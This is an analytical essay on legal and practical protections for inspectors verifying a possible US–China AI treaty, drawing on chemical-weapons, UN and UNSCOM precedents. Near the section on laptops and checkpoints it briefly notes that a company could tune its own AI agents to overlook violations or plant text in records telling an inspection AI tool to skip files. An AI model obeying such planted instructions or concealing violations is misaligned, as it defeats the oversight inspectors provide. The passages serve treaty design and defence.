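| Transit | Protection, subject to any visa requirement | Official acts | As during mission | Diplomats' protection in member states | No general transit clause |
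| Host's own nationals | Official acts only | Covered, unless the host made a reservation | Covered, unless the host made a reservation | No exception | Not eligible |
| Waiver | Sending state may waive | Secretary-General, with a duty in some cases | Secretary-General, with a duty in some cases | Director-General may waive | Inspecting state may waive |
| Expulsion | At any time, without a reason | No procedure | No procedure | Objection takes 30 days and cannot affect a team already announced | Host can require removal on stated grounds |

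### Who decides what was official

Even inspectors with a diplomat's immunity keep it only for official acts after they leave the host country. The host and the sending side may disagree about which acts were official. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, dealt with the status of UN experts in two advisory opinions.

The first concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom a UN human rights body had asked to write a report on young people and human rights. Romania stopped him from travelling to Geneva and claimed that he was too ill to work. It also argued that he had no immunity in Romania because he was in his own country and not on a mission abroad. In December 1989 the Court unanimously rejected this argument. It held that a person can be an expert on mission without a UN employment contract or foreign travel, and that the protections apply against the expert's own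 government unless it made a valid reservation. The Court left it to the UN to decide whether Mazilu should keep the job. The Romanian government fell a week later, so it is not known whether it would have complied.

The second opinion dealt with a problem closer to the one an inspector would face. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges. In 1995 a business magazine published an interview in which he commented on the Malaysian courts, and several companies and individuals sued him for defamation, claiming $112 million in total. The Secretary-General found that he had spoken in his official capacity. The Malaysian government didn't pass this finding on to its courts, which let the first case continue.

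In 1999 the ICJ held by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune for what he had said in the interview. Under its reasoning, the Secretary-General's finding that an act was official creates a presumption, which national courts may set aside only for the most compelling reasons. The ICJ also held that Malaysia should have told its courts about the finding, and that they should have settled immunity before anything else. Cumaraswamy spent years as a defendant despite his immunity.

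An AI inspectorate's director could claim the same authority, but the Court was interpreting the UN convention, so an AI treaty would have to grant it expressly. A two-party agreement may have no such official. If the United States said its inspector had been doing his job and China said he had been spying, neither finding would carry special weight with the other side.

Appeal to the Court would also need both governments' consent. Under the 1946 convention, the Court's opinion on a dispute between the UN and a member is decisive. Romania joined with a reservation to that clause, so the opinion on Mazilu was only advisory. China joined with the same reservation.

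### Iran's detention of an inspector in 2019

On 28 October 2019, guards stopped an IAEA inspector at the entrance to Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Iran refused her entry and cancelled her accreditation, saying that a detector had repeatedly signalled traces of explosives on her. She then left the country.

The IAEA said that Iran had temporarily prevented her from leaving and called this unacceptable. In November, it told its Board that it disagreed with Iran's account of the incident. Diplomats told Reuters that Iran had also taken her travel documents. No neutral body published a finding about the alarm.

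A guard who suspects explosives can reasonably refuse to let an inspector into a nuclear plant, and Iran had the right to withdraw its acceptance of the inspector. But even a real alarm would not have justified keeping her in the country, because an inspector with an expert's protection must be free from detention, and holding her passport can amount to detention even if she isn't locked up. Iran did let her go, and nobody prosecuted her. An AI company could create a similar incident by claiming that its network monitor had found malicious software on an inspector's laptop, which the inspector could not easily disprove at the gate.

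### Why the promise needs domestic law

A treaty binds a government towards other governments, but police officers and judges apply national law, and in some countries a treaty has no force in court until the legislature acts. States that join the UN convention are therefore expected to be able to give effect to it under their own law. Otherwise, their courts may not enforce it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), for example, the US Supreme Court held that an ICJ judgment did not bind Texas courts, because the treaties behind it were not directly enforceable and Congress had passed no law to carry out the judgment.

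The main American statute is the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. The president can designate an organisation to which the United States belongs, which gives its staff immunity from suit for official acts, and can later withdraw the designation. President Clinton designated the OPCW in 1997. Since the act gives ordinary staff only this functional immunity, an AI agreement that promised them a diplomat's protection would need either wording that American courts could apply directly or a new statute.

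The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes it unlawful to obstruct an inspection and sets out how to obtain a warrant. It also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention doesn't contain. A president could presumably find that almost any visit to a leading AI laboratory may threaten national security, so a similar clause in an AI statute could undo the treaty.

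Other countries copy the treaty text into a statute. Australia's *Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities Act 1967* includes the Vienna Convention as its schedule. British legislation similarly includes the inspection rules of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, under the title *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992).

Countries that only host the inspected sites need domestic law too. Soviet inspectors had to visit American missile bases in Western Europe under the INF treaty. Records of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives show that Belgium's government put two agreements before parliament, one with Washington and one with Moscow, to establish the legal basis for these visits. A country that hosts rented AI chips would probably have to do the same.

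People at the inspected site must also know the rules. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention states in its inspection guidance that inspectors have diplomats' privileges and immunities. Including this statement takes almost no effort and may prevent a plant's security guard from causing a diplomatic incident by violating them.

### An inspector in California and another in Shanghai

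The proposal by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A common rule of thumb is to estimate the calculations in a run by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text in the training data. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, just under the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. To check that figure, an inspector would have to learn the size of the model and the amount of data, read the training code to see whether the run matches the declaration, and ask the staff about anything odd. Companies usually keep nearly all of this information secret.

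Suppose a Chinese engineer inspects an AI laboratory's code in California. Under the Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. The Espionage Act could apply if the laboratory did military work and the code related to national defence. The company could also sue her under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

US export regulations also create a risk of prosecution. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. If the code is controlled, showing it to a Chinese inspector on a screen in California may require the same licence as sending it to China. The company would normally have to obtain the licence, and staff who wilfully violate the rules can face up to 20 years in prison. If the inspector flew home with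 a copy, that would be an ordinary export and she could be liable herself.

An American engineer in Shanghai would face similar laws. Chinese criminal law punishes obtaining state secrets for a foreign organisation, and since 2021 it has made obtaining trade secrets for one a separate offence. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended it to documents and data that bear on national security, even if unclassified. China's export control law applies when Chinese companies or citizens transfer controlled technology to foreigners, so it too could cover a conversation in an office.

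The risk of prosecution then depends on the type of immunity:

- With a diplomat's immunity, neither engineer could face arrest or trial during the posting, but neither would have a right to see the code.
- With a UN official's immunity, police could arrest either of them and claim that a particular file was outside the inspection. A court would then have to decide whether reading it was an official act.
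- As experts on mission, they would be safe from arrest until the mission ended. Prosecutors could later charge them over anything that had not been part of it.
- With a CWC inspector's immunity, they would be safe from arrest and trial for everything they did during the visit. If the engineer in California had copied an unrelated algorithm to sell, American prosecutors could charge her after she left and seek her extradition from a third country.
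- With INF or START immunity, the result would be the same, but the host could also have them removed for breaking the inspection rules.

Functional immunity, which covers only official acts, would probably protect an inspector less in Shanghai than in California. Chinese courts hear state-secrets cases in closed session, and the authorities decide what counts as a secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist who had no immunity, was sentenced in 2010 to eight years in prison over a database on China's oil industry that his defence said had not been classified when he bought it. An inspector could have trouble showing that an act was official if the evidence was secret.

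These immunities do not protect employees who answer an inspector's questions. Chemical inspectors may interview a plant's staff only when representatives of the host state are present, and those representatives can object to questions as irrelevant. In an AI laboratory, the representatives could protect employees by confirming that they were allowed to answer, but they could also report employees who said too much.

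Making the disclosure itself lawful would be safer. If a statute authorised companies and employees to give inspectors any information within the mandate, reading the code would not be theft or an unlicensed export. The US export regulations already have a licence exception for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement would need an equivalent, and similar changes to the laws on trade secrets and state secrets in both countries.

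The inspectors' own governments can still prosecute them. Under the Vienna Convention, immunity abroad doesn't exempt diplomats from the courts at home, and nothing in the inspection treaties would prevent an American prosecutor from charging a returning inspector. For example, an American inspector who helped engineers in Shanghai fix an error in their code might well have broken US export law.

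### Evaluators from private organisations

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept have no immunity by default, because someone who works for a company or nonprofit is neither embassy staff nor an international official. A contract with the laboratory can't bind the police. It may permit the evaluator to read the code, which is a good defence against a charge of stealing trade secrets. But that permission doesn't replace an export licence, and it is no defence against a state-secrets charge if the government says the company had no right to share the information. An evaluator sent to Shanghai on these terms would be in much the same position as Xue Feng.

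Governments could give evaluators immunity without making them civil servants. Under the Mazilu opinion, an expert on mission for the UN doesn't need to be on its staff, so an AI treaty could extend the same status to evaluators working for its inspectorate. A bilateral agreement could list them as inspectors if the host country accepted them. Either way, they would act for a public authority and not for their employer, which might not suit an organisation that values its independence from governments.

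### Immunity and accountability

The main reason for broad immunity is that an arrest can stop an inspection even if the charge is baseless. Functional immunity protects inspectors only after someone has decided which of their acts were official, and the Cumaraswamy case shows how long that can take. Broad immunity also makes it harder for a host to use a small offence, such as a traffic violation, to pressure an inspector.

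Chemical weapons inspections are an encouraging but limited precedent. *The privileges and immunities of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a 2015 article, concluded that the organisation had protected its immunities with almost no legal conflicts. But its inspectors had mostly visited declared sites whose owners expected them, and no state had yet requested a short-notice "challenge inspection". A surprise visit to a leading AI laboratory seems unlikely to go as smoothly.

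The objection to broad immunity is that it also protects inspectors who are spies. A government that planted an agent on a team would be unlikely to waive the agent's immunity, and might reward the theft. Expelling the agent would end the spying but wouldn't recover what was taken. An AI inspector could memorize a valuable training method without copying any files.

An international inspectorate reduces this problem because its director has less reason than a rival government to protect an inspector who steals, especially if the treaty makes waiving immunity a duty, as the UN convention does. But a director who waived immunity too readily would leave inspectors exposed to any host with a plausible accusation. Requiring evidence for a waiver, and delaying its effect until the inspector has left, would reduce the risk of a host making an accusation just to stop the inspection.

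A government can also compensate victims without putting the inspector on trial. Under the 1998 American law, people and companies can sue the US government for harm caused by members of a chemical inspection team. The inspector keeps full immunity, and the state that agreed to the inspection pays. This would work well for damaged equipment or a car accident, but less well for AI secrets, because the two sides would have to put a price on an unpublished training method, and the company might have to reveal more of it in court to prove its value.

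## Inspectors' records and the host's secrets

An inspector needs inviolability for her papers, samples, equipment and communications as well as immunity from arrest, because a host that can't arrest her can still search her bag, copy her laptop or block her calls to headquarters. The host has a competing claim to protect its industrial and military secrets, since it agreed only to let her check compliance. These claims can conflict in an AI laboratory, where the file that proves a violation may also be the laboratory's most valuable asset.

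### What chemical inspectors may take home

Under the CWC's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a team's papers, correspondence and records are as inviolable as a diplomat's, and so are the rooms where the team sleeps and works. Inspectors may contact headquarters throughout their stay, in code and on their own certified equipment. Their samples and approved equipment are also inviolable, although the host may check the equipment at the border. Member states that the team only passes through must respect the same protections. The accusing state's observer has the same protection for papers, but not for samples or equipment.

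In return, the host learns nearly everything the inspectors learn. Its own staff normally take the photographs and samples, at the inspectors' request. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph, and the host may keep part of every sample. The host can watch everything the team does and ask for copies of the data the team gathers. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team must give the host its preliminary findings and a list of everything it will take away. The host's representative countersigns the list to show that he has seen it, but he has no right to remove anything from it. An AI company would value such a list because it would know which secrets the inspectors had taken and could plan accordingly.

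The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what inspectors collect. They may request only what their mandate requires, and may not record unrelated information they come across. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up at that plant. If a member state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate, and he may waive the immunity of a staff member responsible for a serious breach. However, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. A company whose secret leaked would have to seek compensation elsewhere, for example under the American law that lets companies sue their own government.

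### Laptops, logs and model checkpoints

Most of the things a chemical inspector handles have a rough equivalent in AI, but the equivalents are harder to protect.

| Chemical inspection | AI inspection | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook and photographs | Laptop with notes, screenshots and code extracts | Someone can copy everything without leaving a trace |
| Plant records | Job logs, internal messages and code | Relevant and unrelated secrets sit in the same files |
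| Seal on a container | Hash of a file | It reveals later changes but not an original forgery |
| Chemical sample | Model checkpoint | The sample may be the company's product |
| Detector | AI tool that reads company data | It may store what it reads, and its behaviour is hard to check |

Two of the CWC's rules apply to an inspector's laptop. The host may check it at the border as equipment, but may not read the notes on it, which count as papers. Unlike checking the serial number of a chemical detector, switching on a laptop might reveal a great deal about the last inspection. Inspectors could avoid this problem by bringing a blank laptop for the host to examine and keeping their notes on a separate encrypted drive that the treaty treats as papers.

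Inspectors could leave many files behind if they took a *hash* of each, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash. For a model with 30 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a *checkpoint*, or saved copy of the parameters, takes up 60 gigabytes, while a common type of hash takes up 32 bytes. An inspector could carry the hash home, leave the checkpoint in a sealed store, and calculate the hash again on the next visit to check that the file had not changed.

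A matching hash would show that the file had not changed since the first visit, but not that it was genuine to begin with. Hashes can also leak a little information. If an inspector suspects that a company used a particular public dataset, she can hash her own copy and see whether the hashes match. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it, and revealing the number only if a dispute arises.

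The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is designed to keep files on site. Its technical body would get supervised access to the code and data for a declared training run, with a log of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. Inspectors "may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility". Read literally, the ban could cover an inspector's own typed notes. The ban protects the host's secrets but leaves the inspector with little proof of what she saw.

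Yet the same article requires the host to give the technical body checkpoints on request, including the finished model. The body must also share information about declared runs with the United States and China. The finished model could therefore leave through official channels, even though an inspector couldn't take home a page of a log. Anyone who stole the model from the technical body could run it without paying to train it. The draft requires the body to have "robust security practices" but leaves the details of monitoring to an annex.

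The AI tools that inspectors use may be the hardest equipment to regulate. If inspectors searched the records with the company's own AI agents, as AI Frontiers would allow, the company could adjust the agents to overlook a violation. An outside agent running on its developer's servers would send the laboratory's records off site with every search. Running it on an isolated machine at the site, which the two sides wipe afterwards, would reduce this risk.

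The CWC's equipment rules offer a starting point. The OPCW keeps its approved equipment in its own custody and protects each item against tampering. A host could check an AI tool by comparing its hash with that of an approved version. But a match would show only that the tool was the approved one. Nobody can yet read a model's parameters and rule out hidden behaviour. The company might also plant text in its records that instructs the tool to skip certain files.

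Even the inspectors' searches are sensitive, because they reveal what the inspectors suspect. Chemical weapons inspectors must let the host observe their verification activities, but they may communicate with headquarters in code. An AI agreement would have to settle which of these rules applies to questions that inspectors type into an AI tool.

### The Red Cross agreement with Luxembourg

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has an agreement with Luxembourg that applies inviolability directly to data and servers. The ICRC helps victims of armed conflict and depends on governments trusting it to keep their conversations confidential. It signed the agreement in June 2022, before opening a delegation for cyberspace in Luxembourg, and the agreement took effect in September 2023. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025), written by two ICRC staff members,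 explains how the agreement works.

They distinguish inviolability from immunity in two ways. Immunity matters only where there is some connection to legal proceedings, while inviolability forbids interference of any kind. Inviolability also obliges the host to protect the thing in question. The agreement turns these general duties into specific ones:

- Data, software and servers that the ICRC owns, uses or holds are part of its archives. They are inviolable wherever they are, even if another company stores them.
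- Luxembourg may not interfere with them "by cyber means" or intercept the ICRC's data in transit.
- Officials may not enter the ICRC's part of a data center without its approval. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency.
- If the government provides the data center, it must protect it as well as it protects its own.
- Luxembourg must exclude ICRC data from any agreement with another state on exchanging data for criminal investigations.
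- Nobody may force the staff of the ICRC's contractors to disclose what they learned while working for it.

The clause on criminal investigations addresses a risk that an AI inspectorate could easily overlook. If the inspectorate keeps its records with a commercial cloud provider, a government could obtain them without the inspectorate knowing. Laws such as the American CLOUD Act of 2018 allow two governments to agree to let each other demand data directly from cloud companies, and some of these laws also allow a government to forbid the company to tell its customer.

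Sharing data can make it unclear whose they are. Raab-Gray and Marelli cite two legal scholars, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who think that an organisation keeps control of data as long as it can access, change, delete or transfer them. An inspector with read-only access to a laboratory's logs can't change or delete them, so by this test the logs would probably remain the company's, and only her copies would be inviolable. If a treaty forbade her to take copies away, she could store them on a locked server at the site that only the inspectorate controlled. The wording that protects the ICRC's rented part of a data center would suit such a server.

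Luxembourg, however, is an unusually easy host because it isn't under inspection and has little reason to read the ICRC's files. The host of an AI inspection would badly want to know what the inspectors had found. It could break into their server remotely and leave no proof, or declare an emergency to get officials into the server room. The agreement also obliges Luxembourg to share certain information about cyber operations that threaten the ICRC's systems, but an inspectorate could hardly rely on its host to report the host's own hacking. It would need encryption and tamper-evident seals as well as a legal promise.

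### UNSCOM in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows how both claims can fail. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It also assisted the IAEA's nuclear inspectors there. In May 1991, an exchange of letters with Iraq setting out the rights, privileges and immunities of UNSCOM's staff took effect.

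On 23 September 1991 a team of nuclear inspectors entered a building in Baghdad at short notice and found records of a nuclear weapons programme. An Iraqi officer told them they couldn't remove anything, according to a press release by the United Nations (1991). The United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology records that Iraqi officials confiscated some of the documents. The inspectors then found a second set and refused to give it up. Iraq wouldn't let them leave with it, and they spent four days in the car park.

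The second set included personnel files. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, said that they would show how the nuclear programme was organised, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*. Iraq complained in a *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying them. Ekeus had a good reason to want the files, but Iraq's concern also had some basis, because a foreign intelligence service could use a list of weapons scientists to recruit or harm them. An AI laboratory's staff list would be similarly useful to both inspectors and foreign intelligence services.

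The Security Council's president declared that UNSCOM alone could decide which documents were subject to inspection. The inspectors had a legal right to the records, but Iraq released the team only after another statement threatened enforcement action by Council members. The inspectors left with some 25,000 pages, over 700 rolls of film and 19 hours of video.

During the standoff, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, claimed that the inspectors wanted the documents "for CIA purposes", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The US government dismissed this as nonsense. But on 30 September UNSCOM admitted that inspectors had described the contents of some documents to the State Department by satellite telephone (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington*, 1991). They had done so for two days before UN officials found out and ordered them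 to stop. Of the 44 inspectors, 27 were American. The calls don't prove that any of them worked for the CIA, but they show that inspectors can use the private communications they need for their work to pass a host's secrets to another government.

Intelligence services later became much more involved. According to Time, UNSCOM began serious spying in 1992 to find weapons that Iraq was hiding. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used this spying to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. US officials said that any intelligence was a by-product of the inspections, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999).

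That March, Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that American agents had also eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for three years through UNSCOM teams, without the commission's knowledge. His sources were US government employees and classified documents. According to a summary by CBS News, the agents hid their equipment inside UNSCOM's when the commission changed the video system that monitored distant sites. An AI inspectorate that put monitoring devices in a data center would face the same risk. It would need its own technicians to install the devices, and the host would need a right to examine them.

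Iraq had already stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before the air strikes, so the spying can't by itself explain why UNSCOM lost access. But the reports of spying gave Iraq a respectable argument for keeping inspectors out. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. A UN panel recommended using UN employees where possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new commission.

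### Managed access, step by step

Under managed access, a host that hides something must clear up the suspicion in some other way. The CWC's rules for challenge inspections, in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, set out the procedure:

1. During the briefing at the site, the host may point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion.
2. The team writes an inspection plan listing the areas it wants to enter, and shows it to the host.
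3. The two sides negotiate where the inspectors may go, what they may do there, and what the host will do or provide itself. The inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable.
4. The host protects its secrets. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit a chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present.
5. If the host doesn't want to open every building, it can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage. They can do the same with the contents of a sensitive building.
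6. For anything it still withholds, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.
7. The inspection ends within 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The team may not keep irrelevant material.
8. The host receives a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of the version it circulates. The OPCW decides whether to agree. The report also assesses how much access the host gave.

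The host must allow as much access as it can, but it may take account of constitutional limits on searches and protect its national security. It may not use either to hide a violation.

Some of the rules would work badly in AI. Staff at a chemical plant can log off the computers and still show inspectors the tanks, but in a data center inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. An AI agreement would have to require the host to keep the relevant machines on and their logs intact. The limit on chemical analysis would be easier to adapt. Inspectors could run an agreed program that analyzes the training code and reports only how many calculations the run needed and whether that exceeded the permitted number, so they wouldn't have to read the code themselves. Both sides would first have to confirm that the program worked and that the company had given it the real code.

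If inspectors could choose a random sample of records to read, they would be more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 job records and a forbidden project appears in 20 of them. Inspectors who read 100 records at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20, while the company exposes only a tenth of its records. If the project appears in just one record, their chance falls to 10%. A big training run leaves traces on thousands of chips, so sampling would be better at catching it than a small experiment with a new method.

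### How much a host can afford to reveal

Even careful inspectors have to learn something about what they inspect. Rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, although an agreement could save both sides the cost of building them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure its rival that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. They argue that often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

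In a simplified model, let *a* be the least a state must reveal for its rival to trust the agreement, and *s* the most it can reveal without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if *a* is no greater than *s*. Managed access reduces *a* because the host can prove the same point while revealing less. Better methods of cheating increase *a* because inspectors have to see more.

The nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963 show how hard it can be to agree on a level of inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, which would also create opportunities for spying. In War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty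 each government should accept.

A made-up example shows why neither number was technically correct. If instruments recorded 20 suspicious events in a year and one was a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35% chance. With two secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 28% and 59%. Seven inspections were better than three, but a government determined to cheat might have taken the risk with either number. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests except those underground.

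Daley argues that progress in AI could make this problem worse. Better analysis would help inspectors find a forbidden training run, but it would also help them infer things the host never agreed to reveal. A series of simple reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is in a crisis. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, or store them until it had an AI system that could extract more from them.

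In the simplified condition, better analysis reduces *a* because inspectors need less data to detect cheating. It also reduces *s* because each piece of data reveals more. Whether agreement becomes easier or harder depends on which falls faster, and nobody has measured this for AI. Daley's argument is a good reason to doubt that better technology will solve the problem by itself, but it doesn't show that agreement will become impossible.

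Less detailed reports would protect the host's secrets but make violations harder for inspectors to detect. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their maximum speed, could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 56 hours, using only 8% of a month's computing. A report giving one total for each month would hide the laboratory's schedule, but could easily hide a forbidden run too. An hourly report would make the run easier to spot, but would also show a rival when the laboratory started and stopped its experiments.

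Daley proposes that monitoring systems should have "filterability", meaning that they would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The CWC's countersigned list does this for papers and samples. Daley admits that it is still a matter of conjecture whether anyone could do it for AI computing against a hostile state. The host could check the contents of a device, but not what an inspector remembered or what a rival's analysts would later infer.

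### Do the secrets leak anyway?

If a laboratory's secrets were already reaching its rivals, a host would lose little by admitting inspectors. AI Frontiers takes roughly this view. It says secrets can leak through job changes, bribery, hacking, published research, Slack messages about breakthroughs, and spyware hidden in hardware. It concludes that the secrets of any country that raced ahead would soon reach its rival.

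The commentary gives no figures for how much leaks or how fast. The claim is most convincing for general ideas, which an employee can explain in a conversation. It is weaker for detailed code, large training datasets and finished models. In 2023, for example, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and read employees' discussions, but reportedly did not reach the systems that held the company's models.

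In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Theft could explain such a short lag, but so could published research and independent discovery. A secret could still be worth a great deal during those six months.

Inspectors would learn more than most spies. A spy usually gets fragments and can't easily ask what they mean or whether they are genuine. Whole-lab inspectors could search years of messages and then question the engineers who wrote them. They could also learn which methods had failed, something companies seldom publish. How much each side gained would depend on which side was ahead.

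The argument about leaks is also hard to reconcile with the case for inspections. If foreign spies could already see everything in a laboratory, they could detect violations themselves and nobody would need inspectors. AI Frontiers could rightly reply that stealing one method is much easier than making sure that no forbidden work is going on anywhere, but this implies that inspectors would see a lot that spies miss. Leaks probably make inspection less harmful to the host than a company would claim, but some harm remains, and leaks are a poor reason to drop managed access.

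### Inspectors who leave for industry

An inspector can also take secrets to her next employer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the top of the IAEA and OPCW pay range at $130,000 a year, and the lowest pay for senior jobs at leading AI companies at $500,000. Even the best-paid inspector could therefore almost quadruple her income by taking one of those jobs. If an AI inspectorate copied the OPCW's seven-year limit on service, the problem would get worse, because even inspectors who wanted to stay would have to look for other work.

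OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the convention forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that. Five years would be long enough to protect most AI methods. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so much of what an inspector knew would be out of date well before the agreement ended.

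Enforcing the agreement would be harder. A former inspector who knows that an expensive method failed at one laboratory can save a competitor months by advising against that method. She can do this without copying a file or explaining her advice, so the first laboratory would struggle to prove where the advice came from.

The inspectorate could instead stop inspectors from joining an AI company for two years after they leave, and pay them during that time. An inspectorate of 100 people who each served seven years would lose about 14 a year. Paying each of them $500,000 a year for two years would cost about $14 million for each year's leavers, far less than the price of a large data center. The rule would probably need a basis in law as well as in the inspectors' contracts, because California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that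 stop people from working for a competitor.

A two-year ban would also reduce the risk that an inspector will avoid annoying a company she is inspecting because she hopes to work there. But it might put off the best candidates, who would be giving up a high salary now and an easy return to the industry later. Raising inspectors' pay would help recruitment, though few governments are likely to approve salaries of $500,000 for international officials.

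## Physical safety during crises and war

Immunity and inviolability protect inspectors from the host's police, courts and customs officers, but not from snipers, roadside bombs or missiles. Since 2013, attackers have hit or shot at teams working for international inspectors at least four times, in Syria and Ukraine. None of these attacks killed an inspector, partly because of armoured cars and partly, it seems, because of luck.

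### Who has to protect an inspector

The host state has the main duty to protect inspectors. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, it must take "all appropriate steps" to prevent an attack on a diplomat's person, freedom or dignity, and the CWC gives its inspectors the same protection. The host must make a serious effort but doesn't have to guarantee their safety. In 1980 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iran had broken this duty when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, because the government knew of the danger, had the means to act and did nothing. The ruling didn't free the hostages, who went home in January 1981, after 444 days, under a deal that Algeria brokered.

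In December 1994 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Safety of United Nations and Associated Personnel, in response to a growing number of deliberate attacks on its staff. States that join the convention must make it a crime to murder, kidnap or otherwise attack these people, or to attack their offices, homes or vehicles violently enough to endanger them. They must also make it a crime to attempt or order such an attack, or to threaten one in order to coerce someone. A state that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite or prosecute them. Anyone who captures UN staff on duty must release them promptly once their identity is clear, and may not interrogate them. The ban on interrogation would be especially valuable to an AI inspector who knows a laboratory's secrets.

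The 1994 Convention on the Safety of United Nations and Associated Personnel would protect few AI inspectors. It covers people in a "United Nations operation", which a UN body has to set up and control. The operation must also aim to keep or restore international peace, unless the Security Council or General Assembly has declared an exceptional risk to its staff. IAEA officials qualify if they are working in the area of such an operation. The OPCW isn't named, so OPCW inspectors would normally qualify only if they were there by agreement with the UN. The convention would not protect American and Chinese engineers inspecting each other's laboratories under a treaty between the two countries. A 2005 protocol extended it to some aid and peacebuilding work, but not to arms inspection. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

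Even where the convention applies, it covers only intentional attacks, so it wouldn't help an inspector injured by a stray missile. If a government itself ordered the attack, it would have to prosecute its own officers or hand them over. The 1973 convention on crimes against diplomats and other protected persons may suit AI inspectors better. It covers agents of states and international organisations who are entitled to special protection under international law. It doesn't require a UN operation, and both the United States and China have joined it. An AI treaty that gave inspectors a diplomat's inviolability would probably bring them under it.

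Inspectors are civilians in wartime, and the law of armed conflict forbids either side from targeting them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. An inspector who told an enemy air force where to aim could lose this protection while doing so. An army may still attack the data center where inspectors are working if the center contributes effectively to military action, destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with that advantage. The attacker should warn civilians first unless circumstances don't permit it. The risk to two inspectors would carry little weight against the military advantage of destroying a data center that trains military AI.

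### Crossing a front line

An inspection convoy in a war zone needs the consent of every party that could attack it. Its planners usually give each side the route, the timing and a description of the vehicles, and ask for a pause in the fighting. Host forces escort the convoy to their last checkpoint, and the other side takes over at its own first checkpoint. No one controls the stretch between the two checkpoints, and the worst attacks in Syria happened after convoys had left their government escorts.

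On 26 August 2013 a UN team that included OPCW experts set out to investigate a chemical attack on the suburbs of Damascus five days earlier. The government and opposition groups had agreed to stop fighting for five hours a day, but unidentified snipers shot repeatedly at the team's first car in the buffer zone. The government and the opposition blamed each other for the shooting. The team drove back to the government checkpoint, changed cars and went on to the suburb of Moadamiyah, where it had time for only a short visit. It postponed the next day's trip, visited other suburbs on 28 and 29 August, and reported in September that it had found clear and convincing evidence of sarin.

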